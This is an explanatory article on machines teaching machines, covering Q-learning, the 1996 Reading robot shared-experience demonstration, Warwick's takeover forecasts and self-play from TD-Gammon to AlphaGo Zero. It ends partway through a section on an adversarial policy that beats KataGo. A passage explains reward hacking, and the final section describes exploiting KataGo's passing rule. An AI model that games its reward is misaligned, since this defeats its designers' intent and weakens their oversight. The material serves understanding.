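# Machines teaching machines: deep reinforcement learning and the claim that skills need no human programmer

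## What it means for one machine to teach another

In machine learning, a computer system acquires a skill from data or practice rather than from rules written by a programmer. People usually prepare the data or arrange the practice, but sometimes another machine does part of that work. A large neural network may label examples for a smaller one, a robot may send a record of its attempts to a second robot, and a language model may grade the answers of another model that is still in training. The system that supplies the training signal is usually called the teacher and the system that learns from it the student, though neither term implies that the machine has any notion of teaching.

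In a well-known early case from November 1996, a small wheeled robot in Reading, England, passed what it had learned about avoiding obstacles over the internet to a robot in Buffalo, New York. The Reading robot's makers said that no human had taught or programmed the second robot. This is the strong form of the claim, that a machine rather than a person taught the second machine. The weak form requires only that a machine supplied part of the signal that the second machine learned from.

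Few people today would dispute the weak form. The strong form is harder to satisfy than it sounds, because people can shape a skill without ever demonstrating it. The two robots ran without remote control, but Goldbaum's *Robot Teachers*, the University at Buffalo's own report of the event, quotes a member of the Reading team as saying they had given the robots two rules: going forward is good, and moving away from objects is good. Those rules largely determined what the second robot would learn, whichever machine taught it.

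### Learning by trial and error

Many claims of this sort involve reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error, where actions that lead to higher reward become more likely. At each step the learner observes its situation, called the state, as sensor readings, a board position or the pixels of a screen. It takes an action, the situation changes, and it receives a number, called the reward, that measures how good that step was. The rule that turns situations into actions is the learner's policy, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over the long run. A learner that always picks the action with the best record so far may never find out that another action leads to more reward, so it also has to try some actions at random, which is called exploration.

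Q-learning is one of the simplest ways to do all this. Christopher Watkins introduced it in 1989, and Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, describe it as a method that keeps improving its evaluations of particular actions in particular states. The learner stores one number, Q(s, a), for every situation s and action a. The number estimates the total future reward if the learner takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. After every step the learner revises the number for the action it has just taken:

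new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate among the actions available there. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The step size α sets how far a single experience can move the estimate. The bracket is the difference between what the step now seems to be worth and what the learner had estimated before taking it.

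A robot starts on tile A of a two-tile corridor, with a wall to the left of A and a charger to the right of tile B. It earns 10 for reaching the charger, which ends the run, and −1 for any other move. Every estimate starts at 0, the learning rate α is 0.5 and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

On the first run the robot happens to go right twice. The step from A to B changes the estimate for "right on A" to 0 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = −0.5. The step from B to the charger changes the estimate for "right on B" to 0 + 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5. "Left on A" is still at 0, so the wrong move now has the higher estimate on A. Suppose that on the second run a random exploratory step takes the robot right anyway. The best estimate on B is now 5, so the update for "right on A" gives −0.5 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.5) = 1.5. The correct move now has the higher estimate, because the reward for reaching the charger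 has begun to affect the estimate on the starting tile.

Watkins and Dayan proved that the estimates converge to the correct values if the learner keeps trying every action in every situation and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate.

The update formula uses only the situation, action, reward and next situation from a single step, no matter which machine took that step. A second robot could apply the same formula to the first robot's records and arrive at the same estimates, as long as the two have the same sensors, motors and rewards. Records that one learner sends to another in this way are called shared experience, and they are probably the most direct way for one machine to teach another.

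### What a deep network adds

A table of estimates is enough for a corridor with two tiles, but not for a video game. The screen can show more distinct pictures than any computer could list, and a table is no help with a picture that has never come up. For this reason, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) call the table approach "totally impractical" in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

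The table was replaced with a deep neural network, a function built from many layers of adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in the picture and outputs one estimate for each available action. Training changes the weights to shrink the squared gap between the network's estimate and the Q-learning target, r + γ × max Q(s′, a′). Since all pictures pass through the same weights, a correction after one picture also shifts the estimates for similar ones, so the network generalises to situations that were not in its training. Deep reinforcement learning is reinforcement learning in which such a network chooses the actions or estimates their value.

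Shared weights also make the learning unstable, because a correction for one situation can spoil the estimates for others. Mnih and colleagues dealt with this by storing the latest million steps and training on random samples of them, a technique called experience replay. So the network learned mostly from steps taken by older versions of itself.

Deep reinforcement learning is usually dated from the Atari results of 2013 to 2015. In 2013, Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to play seven games from the screen and the score. It beat earlier methods on six of them and a human expert on three. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, reported a larger DeepMind trial in which a newer network beat earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of 49 games and passed 75% of a professional player's level on more than half. Mnih and colleagues had started from a backgammon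 program that Gerald Tesauro built about twenty years earlier by combining a small neural network with reinforcement learning. Follow-up attempts in other games had gone badly. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that researchers widely thought neural networks were too slow and inaccurate for games, and that a number of master's theses had seemed to confirm this.

### What a teacher can supply

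A teacher can enter this process at several points.

- Experience. The teacher sends records of situations, actions and rewards, and the student applies its own update to them.
- Example actions. The teacher shows or suggests what to do. In the framework that Torrey and Taylor proposed in 2013, a trained agent offers advice on request. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also covers a stricter variant, in which the teacher monitors the student constantly and steps in whenever its own policy would have chosen differently. The teacher can also pass on the probability it gives to each action, and training a student to reproduce such outputs is called distillation.
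- Rewards. The teacher scores what the student does. Reid (2020), in *Student/Teacher Advising through Reward Augmentation*, folded the teacher's feedback into the student's ordinary reward, so that the student needed no separate machinery for taking advice. Learning in a one-player game sped up significantly, though Reid also gives examples of pitfalls.
- Tasks. The teacher chooses what the student practises on and in what order, which researchers call a curriculum. The reasoning in *Learning Curriculum Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) is that a learner stuck on a hard task can train on easier ones first and carry its estimates over as a starting point.
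- The learning rule itself. Here a machine alters the procedure by which the student learns. According to *Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)* (2022), a survey of the field, what a machine might tune runs from a single numerical setting to the entire algorithm.

The ways one machine can teach another differ greatly in how much control people hand over. A teacher that supplies records or example actions usually leaves the goal unchanged, because the student is still trained on the reward that people wrote. A teacher that supplies the rewards defines success. A teacher that supplies the tasks determines what the student will be able to do, and its choices may be hard to reconstruct from the trained student.

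### What somebody has to settle first

Before learning starts, someone or something has to decide six things. The 2013 Atari network is a good test case because it had so little built-in knowledge of the games it played.

| Matter | Question | The Atari network of 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | What does the learner observe? | The last four screens, in grey, at 84 × 84 pixels |
| Available actions | What can it do? | Each game's own 4 to 18 moves, with a new choice only every few frames |
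| Reward | Which number tells it how well it is doing? | The change in score, cut to +1, 0 or −1 |
| Tasks | What does it practise on, and from which starting situations? | Seven Atari games |
| Learning rule | How does practice change the policy? | Q-learning on stored steps, with the share of random actions falling from 100% to 10% |
| When to stop | When does an attempt end, and when does training end? | At the end of a game; after 10 million frames |

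Mnih and colleagues gave the network no information about any particular game, did not show it how to play, and used the same settings for all seven games. People still made every choice listed in the table, and some of those choices had side effects. Changing every positive reward to +1 and every negative reward to −1 let the same settings work across games with very different scoring, but it also left the network unable to tell a large gain from a small one.

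Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*, tested how much these choices matter by removing them one at a time from standard simulated robot tasks. A robot hand scored 38,777 with all of the engineers' choices in place. It scored 0 when any one of three was removed: the finely graded reward, the rule that cuts failed attempts short, or the varied starting positions. A simulated humanoid kept more than two thirds of its score without the graded reward, but dropped to 0 when it received unprocessed inputs. The engineers' choices did not always help. The hand's score rose to 141,155 when it practised towards a single goal position instead of many. Park and colleagues argue that this manual work holds back reinforcement learning in robotics far more than the learning algorithm does.

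They also describe a loop in which engineers train a policy, watch how it behaves, change the set-up and train again. A final run can therefore finish without anyone touching it and still depend on many rounds of human correction. When the makers of a system report "no human intervention", that may be true of the last run but leave out the earlier ones.

Machines can take over some of this work, but by 2025 few researchers had tried to automate the whole set-up. *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design* (2025) calls the subject underexplored and finds just one earlier algorithm for the purpose, which only chose the inputs.

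The six matters are a test of the strong claim. For any system that supposedly learned without people, one can ask who settled each matter, and whether a person could have settled it differently and produced a different skill.

### Transfer

Teaching a skill is of little use if the skill works only in the setting where the teacher learned it. Transfer measures how well a skill works in a new setting, and there are four kinds.

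A skill may pass from one learner to another that faces the same task, for example from a large network to a small one. *Reward as Observation* (2026) still lists distillation from an expert policy among the popular methods. *Agents Teaching Agents* (Da Silva, Warnell and colleagues, 2020), however, reserves the word "instruction" for information that a teacher gives during training, without detailed knowledge of the student's internals, in a form the student can interpret. By that definition, copying a trained network from one robot into another is not instruction. It would still satisfy a literal reading of the strong claim, since no human programs the second robot, which suggests that the literal reading is too broad.

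Transferring a skill to a robot with a different body requires translation. Robots from two manufacturers may have different sensors and motors, and a robot with legs cannot directly use a record of wheel speeds. For transfer to another task, the question is whether, for example, a robot that has learned to pick up cups can learn to stack plates faster as a result.

The fourth kind is transfer from simulation to the real world. Park and colleagues say so much robotics relies on it because a real robot needs someone to watch over it and reset it after each attempt, and takes a long time to learn useful behaviour. A simulator removes most of that burden, but people first have to model the world in software, and a cluttered kitchen is very hard to model.

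Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in their survey *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort methods partly by how much fresh practice the student needs in the new setting. At one end is zero-shot transfer, where the student performs the new task with no further training. At the other, the lesson only shortens the training the student still needs. The distinction bears on the strong claim because a student that needs a lot more practice also needs somebody to set it up, and the six matters then arise again.

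### Reward hacking and oversight

A learner maximises the reward it receives, which may differ from what its designers had in mind. Earning a high reward in a way they did not intend is called reward hacking. Suppose a programmer rewards a chess program for each piece it captures, expecting captures to lead to wins. The program may learn to take pieces at every opportunity and lose the game. Mnih and colleagues mention a similar case from before 2013, in which Atari-playing networks produced by a process modelled on evolution exploited design flaws in several of the games.

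A person who wrote the reward can at least reread it and find the mistake. That is harder when the reward comes from another network, because nobody can read its weights like a rule. Oversight is people's ability to see what a system is learning from, judge it, and correct or stop the training. People can exercise it in each of the six matters, and a machine that takes one over may leave them with less to inspect. Bad lessons can also be deliberate. Da Silva and colleagues list malicious instructions from a compromised teacher among the problems that research on machine teaching has only partly answered and sometimes neglected.

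## The robot that taught another robot over the internet, 1996

The robot in Reading was called Bashful, and the one in Buffalo was called Happy. Both belonged to the Seven Dwarfs, a group of small three-wheeled robots from the University of Reading's Department of Cybernetics, where Kevin Warwick was professor. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in people and machines. Each robot was six inches high, weighed about 600 grams and measured distances with ultrasound. Warwick's colleague David Keating had started the research programme six years earlier, and he had the idea of linking two of the robots over the internet.

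The link needed no special equipment. Each robot exchanged radio signals with a personal computer in its own laboratory, and the two computers passed the data across the Atlantic.

### The demonstration and its date

Bashful learned first. It trained itself to move around without bumping into anything, according to *Robohelp*, a short notice in the magazine *Down To Earth*. Happy had travelled from Reading to the University at Buffalo, where it stood in a pen with cardboard walls.

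According to Goldbaum, people in Buffalo then saw Happy stand still while information from Bashful came in. A few moments later it began to move erratically, and soon it was gliding across the floor and avoiding the wall. At one point it started bumping into the wall again, perhaps because the floor was slippery or dust had built up on its wheels. Then it slowed down, which Goldbaum takes as evidence that it was adapting. The robots also swapped roles, and the one that had just learned the lesson taught it to the other. Switching a robot off erased everything it had learned from its partner.

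The experiment probably took place on Friday 15 November 1996, though accounts disagree. The best evidence is a Reuters story from that day, which Blanco-Losada (1996), *Re*, copied to an online discussion list on Saturday 16 November. Reuters dated the experiment to "Friday", and Goldbaum also has it on a Friday. The university's online archive has a press release with the same opening line, University at Buffalo's *Classroom Spans The Globe As Robots Learn A Lesson Via The Internet* (1996), dated 19 September. That was a Thursday, and Reuters is unlikely to have reported a two-month-old event as the day's news, so the archive's date is probably a mistake.

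The 1999 date comes from that year's edition of the *Guinness Book of Records*, which listed the event. *Professor cyborg*, Salon's October 1999 profile of Warwick, added to the confusion by dating it to "last year".

The press reports also differ on what Bashful taught Happy, which matters more than the date. Warwick told reporters that no robot had ever programmed another robot before. Salon reported that Happy learned to zoom around "in the exact same way" as its teacher, which suggests that Bashful sent a finished skill across the Atlantic. In the Reuters story, Bashful gave Happy only a head start by teaching it how to work out its position relative to other objects, and Happy could then learn by trial and error on its own processors.

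### Five situations and nine actions

The group had published a method that would produce this kind of head start. *Shared experience learning on a pair of autonomous mobile robots* (Kelly and Keating, 1996) describes how one robot learns to avoid obstacles and how a second can learn from the first one's attempts.

The robot sorts its ultrasonic sensor readings into five situations: nothing near, or an obstacle some way off to the left, some way off to the right, close on the left, or close on the right. It has two motors, each of which can run forwards, run backwards or stop, giving nine possible actions. For each situation the robot keeps nine probabilities, one per action, which add up to 1. Kelly and Keating call each such set a fuzzy automaton. The robot learns by changing these 45 probabilities.

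Each round of learning goes like this:

1. The sensors determine which of the five situations the robot is in.
2. The robot draws one of the nine actions at random, as if from a roulette wheel on which likelier actions have wider slots.
3. It runs its motors that way for a short time.
4. Two hand-written rules judge the result. With nothing in range, going forward is good. With an object fairly near, getting further away from it is good.
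5. If the result was good, the robot raises the probability of that action in that situation. If it was bad, the robot lowers it.

This is a simpler form of reinforcement learning than Q-learning. The robot evaluates each action by its immediate result, without estimating later results, and it uses no deep network.

An example shows the size of a typical change. The figures are illustrative, and the update is a common textbook rule that may differ in detail from the one at Reading. Suppose a robot that has learned nothing yet finds an obstacle close on its left. All nine actions have the same probability, 1/9 or about 0.11. The draw happens to pick "left wheel forwards, right wheel backwards", which turns the robot to the right and away from the obstacle, so the result counts as good. The rule moves the successful action a tenth of the way towards 1 and shrinks every other action by a tenth:

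successful action: 0.11 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.11) = 0.20

each of the other eight: 0.11 × 0.9 = 0.10

The nine numbers still add up to 1, and next time the robot will make the same turn about twice as often as any other move.

Suppose this robot is Bashful and it sends Happy a record of the attempt. Kelly and Keating's record contains the situation, the action and how good the result was. Happy feeds these into the same rule. If Happy's probabilities were also 1/9, they too change to 0.20 and 0.10, even though Happy has not moved. *The Development of Shared Experience Learning in a Group of Mobile Robots*, Kelly's doctoral thesis from the same department, applies the same principle to groups of robots.

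A record adjusts the student's numbers without overwriting them. If Happy had already made that turn successfully twice, the turn's probability would be 0.28, and Bashful's record would raise it to 0.35. Two robots that exchange records can therefore end up with somewhat different habits, so Salon's "exact same way" is probably too strong if the robots used this method.

Robots need matching sensors and motors to share experience. Happy and Bashful came from the same workshop, so this was about as easy as a transfer between two robots could be.

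### Does sharing help?

The Reading group tested this properly, in experiments that attracted far less attention than the one in Buffalo. In the simplest design, two robots learn at the same time and only one receives the other's records. Kelly, Keating and Warwick (1997), in *Mutual learning by autonomous mobile robots*, found that the robot receiving the records learned faster and more robustly. The comparison is fair because both robots had the same task and the same method, and the records were the only planned difference.

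Sharing in both directions worked too. Kelly and Keating (1998), in *Faster learning of control parameters through sharing experiences of autonomous mobile robots*, compared robots that learned alone with pairs that exchanged records. The pairs settled on their probabilities faster and more repeatably. *Increased learning rates through the sharing of experiences* (Kelly and Keating, 1998) extended the work to four robots, and each additional source of records brought a further gain.

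Some of the gain from sharing is simple arithmetic. A robot that has learned nothing yet and picks among nine actions at equal odds needs about 25 attempts, on average, to try all of them in a given situation. Two robots that pool their records need about half as many each. This probably helps most in the rarest situations, since a robot learns nothing about a close obstacle until it gets near one. But "faster" may only reflect more attempts per minute, since four robots that learn in a quarter of the time have made as many attempts between them as one robot would have made alone.

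Kelly and Keating reported in 1996 that sharing also let robots use higher learning rates, meaning bigger changes after each attempt. Noise ruled this out for a robot learning alone. The example above suggests the likely reason. If the rule moved an action halfway towards 1, a single good result would take it from 0.11 to 0.56, so one false echo or slipping wheel could leave the robot stuck with a bad habit. A second robot's records come from different floors, wheels and moments, so they make the next update more likely to correct the error.

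Kelly's thesis also compared reward with punishment. Using both gave clearly better results than using either alone, and reward alone was much better than punishment alone. The textbook rule again suggests why. When an action fails, the rule lowers its probability from 0.111 to 0.100 and splits the difference among the other eight actions, so each gains little more than 0.001. A failure therefore does little to show which of the other actions is good, whereas a success identifies a good one directly. Under this rule, a robot that learned only from failures could never raise the probability of a single correct action above 1 in 8.

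The robots were small and had one easy task, and the result does not carry over to every kind of learner. In a later test on a control problem, two deep Q-networks that exchanged randomly chosen records did no better than one network alone. Sharing helped only when the networks chose the records more carefully. Still, Levine, Lillicrap and Kalakrishnan (2016), in *How Robots Can Acquire New Skills from Their Shared Experience*, took up the same basic idea for Google's robots twenty years later.

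### Who taught Happy?

The Buffalo demonstration was a much weaker test than these experiments. Neither Goldbaum nor Reuters mentions a comparison robot that learned without Bashful's data. Switching Happy off erased what it had received, so the team could easily have restarted it in the same pen, let it learn alone and timed both runs. Because Happy was also learning by trial and error, nobody can tell without that comparison how much of its smooth steering came from Bashful's data. Its erratic movements after the transfer are consistent with a good head start, but also with learning mostly by itself.

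The larger problem for the claim that no human taught or programmed Happy is that people had decided so much beforehand. If the robots ran the published method, the six matters from the previous section were settled as follows.

| Matter | What people had settled |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Ultrasonic distance readings, in five situations |
| Available actions | Nine combinations of two motors |
| Reward | Forward is good in the open; moving away is good near an object |
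| Tasks | Moving around a small walled pen |
| Learning rule | Raise an action's probability after a good result and lower it after a bad one, for a robot's own attempts and for received records |
| When to stop | People switched the robots on and off |

Bashful settled none of these. What it contributed was experience: it had made attempts that Happy then did not need to make.

The two rules do still leave the robot something to learn. Kelly and Keating stress that the rules are general and give the robot no information about which actions to take. "Get further away", for example, does not specify which wheel to turn. If someone had swapped the cables to the two motors, fixed instructions would have driven the robot into the wall, but a learning robot would have found the new correct settings by itself.

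But there was little to find. Once the robot has settled on a favourite action for each situation, its skill amounts to five choices from a list of nine, which a person could write down in five lines. The rules also allow behaviour that nobody would call steering. A robot that repeatedly drove up to a wall and reversed would be judged good at every step. People had also chosen the situations, and so decided which differences between them the robot could notice. This choice drew criticism. Ashdown and Mitchell (2005), who worked on the Reading robots, acknowledged in *Dynamic automata for mobile robot learning* that critics had called the fixed set of automata arbitrary, and proposed a set that could change.

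No person entered Happy's probabilities or steered it around the pen, and a machine supplied part of what it learned from. But Happy still needed human programmers, because people wrote the program that contained those probabilities. Warwick's statement that one robot had "programmed" another is true only if programming includes adjusting numbers inside a program that people wrote.

It is also uncertain which program the robots ran that day. Neither Goldbaum nor Reuters names the method. Popular accounts often say a neural network controlled Bashful, while the papers on shared experience describe fuzzy automata. The department used both. Mitchell and Keating (1998), in *Neural network control of a simple mobile robot*, describe networks that processed the sensor readings and developed the control strategy for such robots.

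The fuzzy automata are the better guess. Iain Goodhew, the doctoral student who went to Buffalo with Happy, explained the robots' two "instincts" to Goldbaum in almost the same terms that Kelly and Keating used for the two rules in their paper that year. He had also written about the robots with Kelly and Keating in Warwick, Kelly and colleagues (1995), *Behaviour and learning in completely autonomous mobile robots*. Some details don't quite fit. Kelly and Keating describe three sets of ultrasonic sensors, but Goldbaum counts four. Happy reportedly slowed down after hitting the wall, but none of the nine actions is a slower version of another, so it would have had to slow down by mixing in short stops. In the published experiments, both robots moved and learned while they exchanged records, whereas Happy stood still to receive them.

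If the robots used the fuzzy automata, people could oversee the whole lesson, since anyone could print the student's 45 numbers on one sheet of paper and see what it would do near a wall on its left.

### A teacher robot in Edinburgh

Robots were also learning from robots outside Reading. At the University of Edinburgh, Aude Billard, a doctoral student of Gillian Hayes, was working on a student robot that learned words by following a teacher robot around. Times Higher Education's *Sensors on hilly learning curves* (1997) describes the set-up.

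The vocabulary was six radio signals, for "stop", "move" and the four points of the compass. The teacher wandered at random. Whenever it detected the student behind it, it sent "stop" and the compass direction, then moved off again and signalled the student to follow. A small neural network in the student linked each signal to what the student was doing and sensing when the signal arrived, such as whether it was moving or could see a light. Billard said the student learned the vocabulary in half an hour and would then send the right word itself in the matching situation.

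Bashful's records are useless to a robot with other sensors or motors. The Edinburgh teacher instead sent only a label, which the student attached to its own perceptions. Hayes therefore argued that the two robots could have different bodies and sensors. That would be an advantage over the Reading method, but Times Higher Education reports only that the design allowed this and does not describe a trial with two unlike robots.

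People did at least as much of the work as in Reading. They chose the six signals, programmed the student to track its teacher, and programmed the teacher to wander and to send the right signal at the right moment. Unlike Bashful, which had learned from experience, the teacher passed on associations that its programmers had given it. Hayes thought the practical use lay in letting robots agree on their own vocabulary, since they might be able to distinguish situations that people cannot, and people find it hard to imagine how a robot senses the world.

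### Warwick's larger argument

Warwick made a similar point about sensors and drew much more dramatic conclusions. By 1999 he was calling the internet experiment "a fairly simple demonstration" and laughing about its place in the record book. It mattered, he told Salon, because it showed robots learning and adapting when some computer scientists still believed that people could always determine what a machine would do.

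Twenty years later Warwick explained the reasoning in more detail to an interviewer from the Archives of IT, a British oral history charity (Abram, 2019, *Professor Kevin Warwick*). His argument was roughly that a machine that learns bases its decisions on its experience. Because its sensors differ from human senses, it experiences the world differently, and it may reach conclusions its makers did not expect, much as a small child does. His example of the danger is a weapon that learns for itself who its friends and enemies are and mistakes its owners for enemies. The weapon would not need to be especially intelligent to make that mistake.

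This is right as a general point about learning machines, and reward hacking is one form of it. But the Seven Dwarfs are poor evidence for it, because a robot with five situations and nine actions can surprise its makers only in small ways. The most vivid case in the interview does not involve learning. Students at Reading built a robot called Roger to run a half marathon two metres behind Warwick by tracking an infrared transmitter on his back. During the race its sensors picked up the sun, and it sped off towards that and crashed at the side of the road. Roger followed its instructions exactly, but its designers had not considered other sources of infrared light.

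On the day of the demonstration, Warwick told reporters that people were all right for the next ten years, but that there could be "apocalyptic consequences for mankind" after 15 to 20 years. In 1999 Warwick expected machines to roughly match or exceed the power of a human brain in 20 to 30 years, and hoped that people could keep up by connecting their nervous systems to computers. The teaching robots became part of the case for these forecasts. The publisher of the 2004 paperback of *March of the Machines*, Warwick's 1997 book predicting a machine takeover, cites robots that share experiences and teach each other as proof of what Warwick had already achieved.

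The predicted 15 to 20 years ended between 2011 and 2016 without an apocalypse. The 1999 forecast covers 2019 to 2029. In June 2019, Warwick told Abram that machines had not yet reached human-level intelligence but were heading that way.

Critics at the time objected mainly to the forecasts and the publicity. The committee of Britain's largest AI society protested when the Royal Institution invited Warwick to give its 2000 Christmas lectures for young people. Writing for the committee in *Cyborg off his Christmas tree*, Colton (2000) called Warwick "a masterful self-publicist on fashionable but debatable science" whose opinions were far removed from the majority view in AI. Warwick replied that the lectures were meant to get children excited about science. *Cyber don shrugs off attack on credibility* (Times Higher Education, 2000) quoted a Royal Institution director who said a number of the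 28 complaints it had received looked remarkably similar.

Colton's committee had a point about who should speak for the field, but it offered little argument against Warwick's forecasts. Most researchers disagreed with him, which shows only that his view was unusual. The committee said it refrained from long-term predictions, so it had no rival forecast.

Andrew (1999), in *In the Mind of the Machine*, a review of a revised edition of Warwick's book, was fairly sympathetic and thought that building physical robots taught lessons that simulations could miss. But Andrew called what the Seven Dwarfs did elementary, and noted that Warwick admits in the book to an enormous gulf between them and any machine that might challenge people. Andrew thought that Warwick underestimated how much more flexible living things are than any machine yet built, and objected that Warwick compared machines with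 a lone human brain, when rebel machines would face people working together with machines still on their side. In Andrew's view, Warwick was "jumping the gun" by expecting a deliberate takeover soon. Andrew worried more about people using machines against each other, or coming to depend on machines that seemed reliable until an unforeseen bug appeared.

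## Programs that learned by playing against themselves, 1992 to 2026

Bashful's records saved Happy some practice, but a program that plays a board game can do without a partner because it can play both sides. In this method, called self-play, a system trains on games against copies or earlier versions of itself. In a later variant, one copy sets tasks for the other. Board games suit self-play because a computer can play millions of them and the rules determine who won. Self-play is also a good candidate for the strong claim because a system can learn without human opponents or records of human games.

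### Backgammon

The best-known early success was TD-Gammon, the backgammon program from which the Atari work later started. Gerald Tesauro of IBM first showed it at a public tournament in 1992. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that estimates from a position how the game will end. To choose a move, the program scores the position that each legal move would produce and plays the move with the best score for the side whose turn it is. As in Q-learning, training shifts the estimate for each position towards the estimate for the next one. It also corrects the estimates for earlier positions by smaller amounts. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate.

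Tesauro's backgammon network started with random weights, so both sides played badly and a game could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 in normal play. Tesauro was surprised that it learned much at all. In the experiments that built in the least human knowledge, the network received only the number of checkers at each location. After 200,000 games it played about as well as Neurogammon, his earlier program, which had learned from records of expert games and also used hand-made measures of a position, such as the strength of a blockade. Tesauro's 1992 paper, *Temporal Difference Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, reports that the self-taught networks surpassed comparable ones trained on a very large set of human expert data.

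The versions that played champions relied partly on human knowledge. Tesauro gave them Neurogammon's hand-made measures, and after training he added a formula from the 1970s for deciding when to double the stakes. Version 1.0 lost by 13 points over 51 games against three top players. Version 2.1, after 1.5 million games of self-play, lost by one point over 40 games to Bill Robertie, a former world champion. People also learned from the program. For 30 years, experts had played some opening rolls with a bold move called slotting. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a different move. A few top players tried it and won tournaments, and by 1995 slotting had almost vanished from competition.

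The method did not carry over as easily to other games. In Go, the later self-play programs NeuroGo and RLGO reached only a weak amateur level. Tesauro had foreseen some of the reasons. Backgammon's dice lead to varied positions, whereas a program that plays itself at a game without dice may reach only a narrow range of them. It may then develop "some horrible strategy" that works only against itself, and researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go. Dice also help bring every game to an end, so the learner always gets a result. Simple rules such as "exposed checkers are bad" are enough to make a decent backgammon player, but in chess and Go the value of a piece depends much more on the pieces around it.

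### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to control more of the board than the opponent. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. That version, AlphaGo Lee, had first learned to predict human experts' moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and used no human games.

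Training repeats the following steps:

1. The network takes in the position and its recent history. It gives every move a probability, p, and the whole position a value, v, between −1 for a sure loss and +1 for a sure win.
2. A search improves on these first guesses by running 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the result goes into the average value, Q, of every move on the way there.
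3. At each branch, a simulation takes the move with the highest Q + U. The bonus U equals k × p × √(all visits so far) / (1 + visits to this move), where k is a constant. It favours moves that the network rates as likely and that the search has rarely tried.
4. The program plays a move according to how often the search visited it. Early in the game it draws at random in proportion to the visits, and later it takes the most visited move.
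5. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. Each position receives a result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
6. Training adjusts the network so that p comes closer to the search's visit shares, π, and v comes closer to z.

The last step minimises this loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a) + c × (sum of the squared weights)

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result, and the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's. The third keeps the weights small so that the network does not memorise its training games.

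Suppose the network gives three moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In the search, the positions after B turn out better than they first looked, so 400 simulations go to A, 1,120 to B and 80 to C. Dividing by 1,600 gives training targets of 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The second term of the loss is 1.10 for the network's current probabilities and would be 0.75 if they matched the targets, so training raises the probability of B. If the network valued the position at 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. If the player had lost, it would be (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44.

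In this arrangement the search is the teacher and the network is the student, so the training is a form of distillation. The search consults the network 1,600 times and applies the rules of Go, which makes it a far stronger player than the network alone. The final network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its first guess and 5,185 with search, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. As the network improves, so does the search that relies on it, which gives the network something new to learn. The only outside information comes from the rules, which determine which moves are legal and who has won.

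AlphaGo Zero also needed a substitute for the dice that vary play in backgammon. It drew its early moves at random and, before each search, mixed random noise into the network's move probabilities so that any move had some chance of being tried.

### Results, and what people still supplied

AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 under the conditions of the match against Lee Sedol. This result exaggerates the benefit of training without human games, because the two programs also had different networks. When Silver and colleagues tested the network designs separately, the new one added about 1,200 Elo points.

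AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison for AlphaGo Zero because it used the same network design and learning algorithm, though it began by learning from human games and kept some hand-made features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design only to predict expert moves. It predicted them better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player could beat it within 24 hours of starting training.

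DeepMind then applied nearly the same method, under the name AlphaZero, to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In results from 2018, AlphaZero played 1,000 chess games against the champion engine Stockfish, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It won about nine in ten shogi games against Elmo, a champion shogi program. These results answered Tesauro's worry about games without dice, at least for games where a computer can simulate every move exactly.

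Silver and colleagues qualify the phrase "without human knowledge" by listing what they built in. They gave the program the complete rules, including the legal moves in every position and the way to score a finished game. They matched the network to the grid of the board and used the fact that a rotated or mirrored Go position has the same value. They also wrote the learning algorithm and used an automatic optimiser to tune the search settings on a network from a preliminary run. The program received no advice on how to play well, and its final training ran without human intervention, but people had already settled almost everything covered by the six matters in the previous sections.

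The rules were unusually helpful because they gave the program a perfect simulator, which robots lack, and a win-or-loss reward that measures exactly what the designers want.

### The ring that KataGo missed

KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu published in 2019, learns by self-play as AlphaZero did. By 2022 it was far stronger than any human player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker learned much as KataGo had, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo and trained only on its own moves. Its search also used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but the attacker had no access to the network's weights.

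The first attacker exploited the rule that a Go game ends when both players pass. KataGo passed while the attacker still had stones in KataGo's territory. Under the scoring rules KataGo had trained with, territory containing opposing stones does not count, so the attacker passed too and won. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

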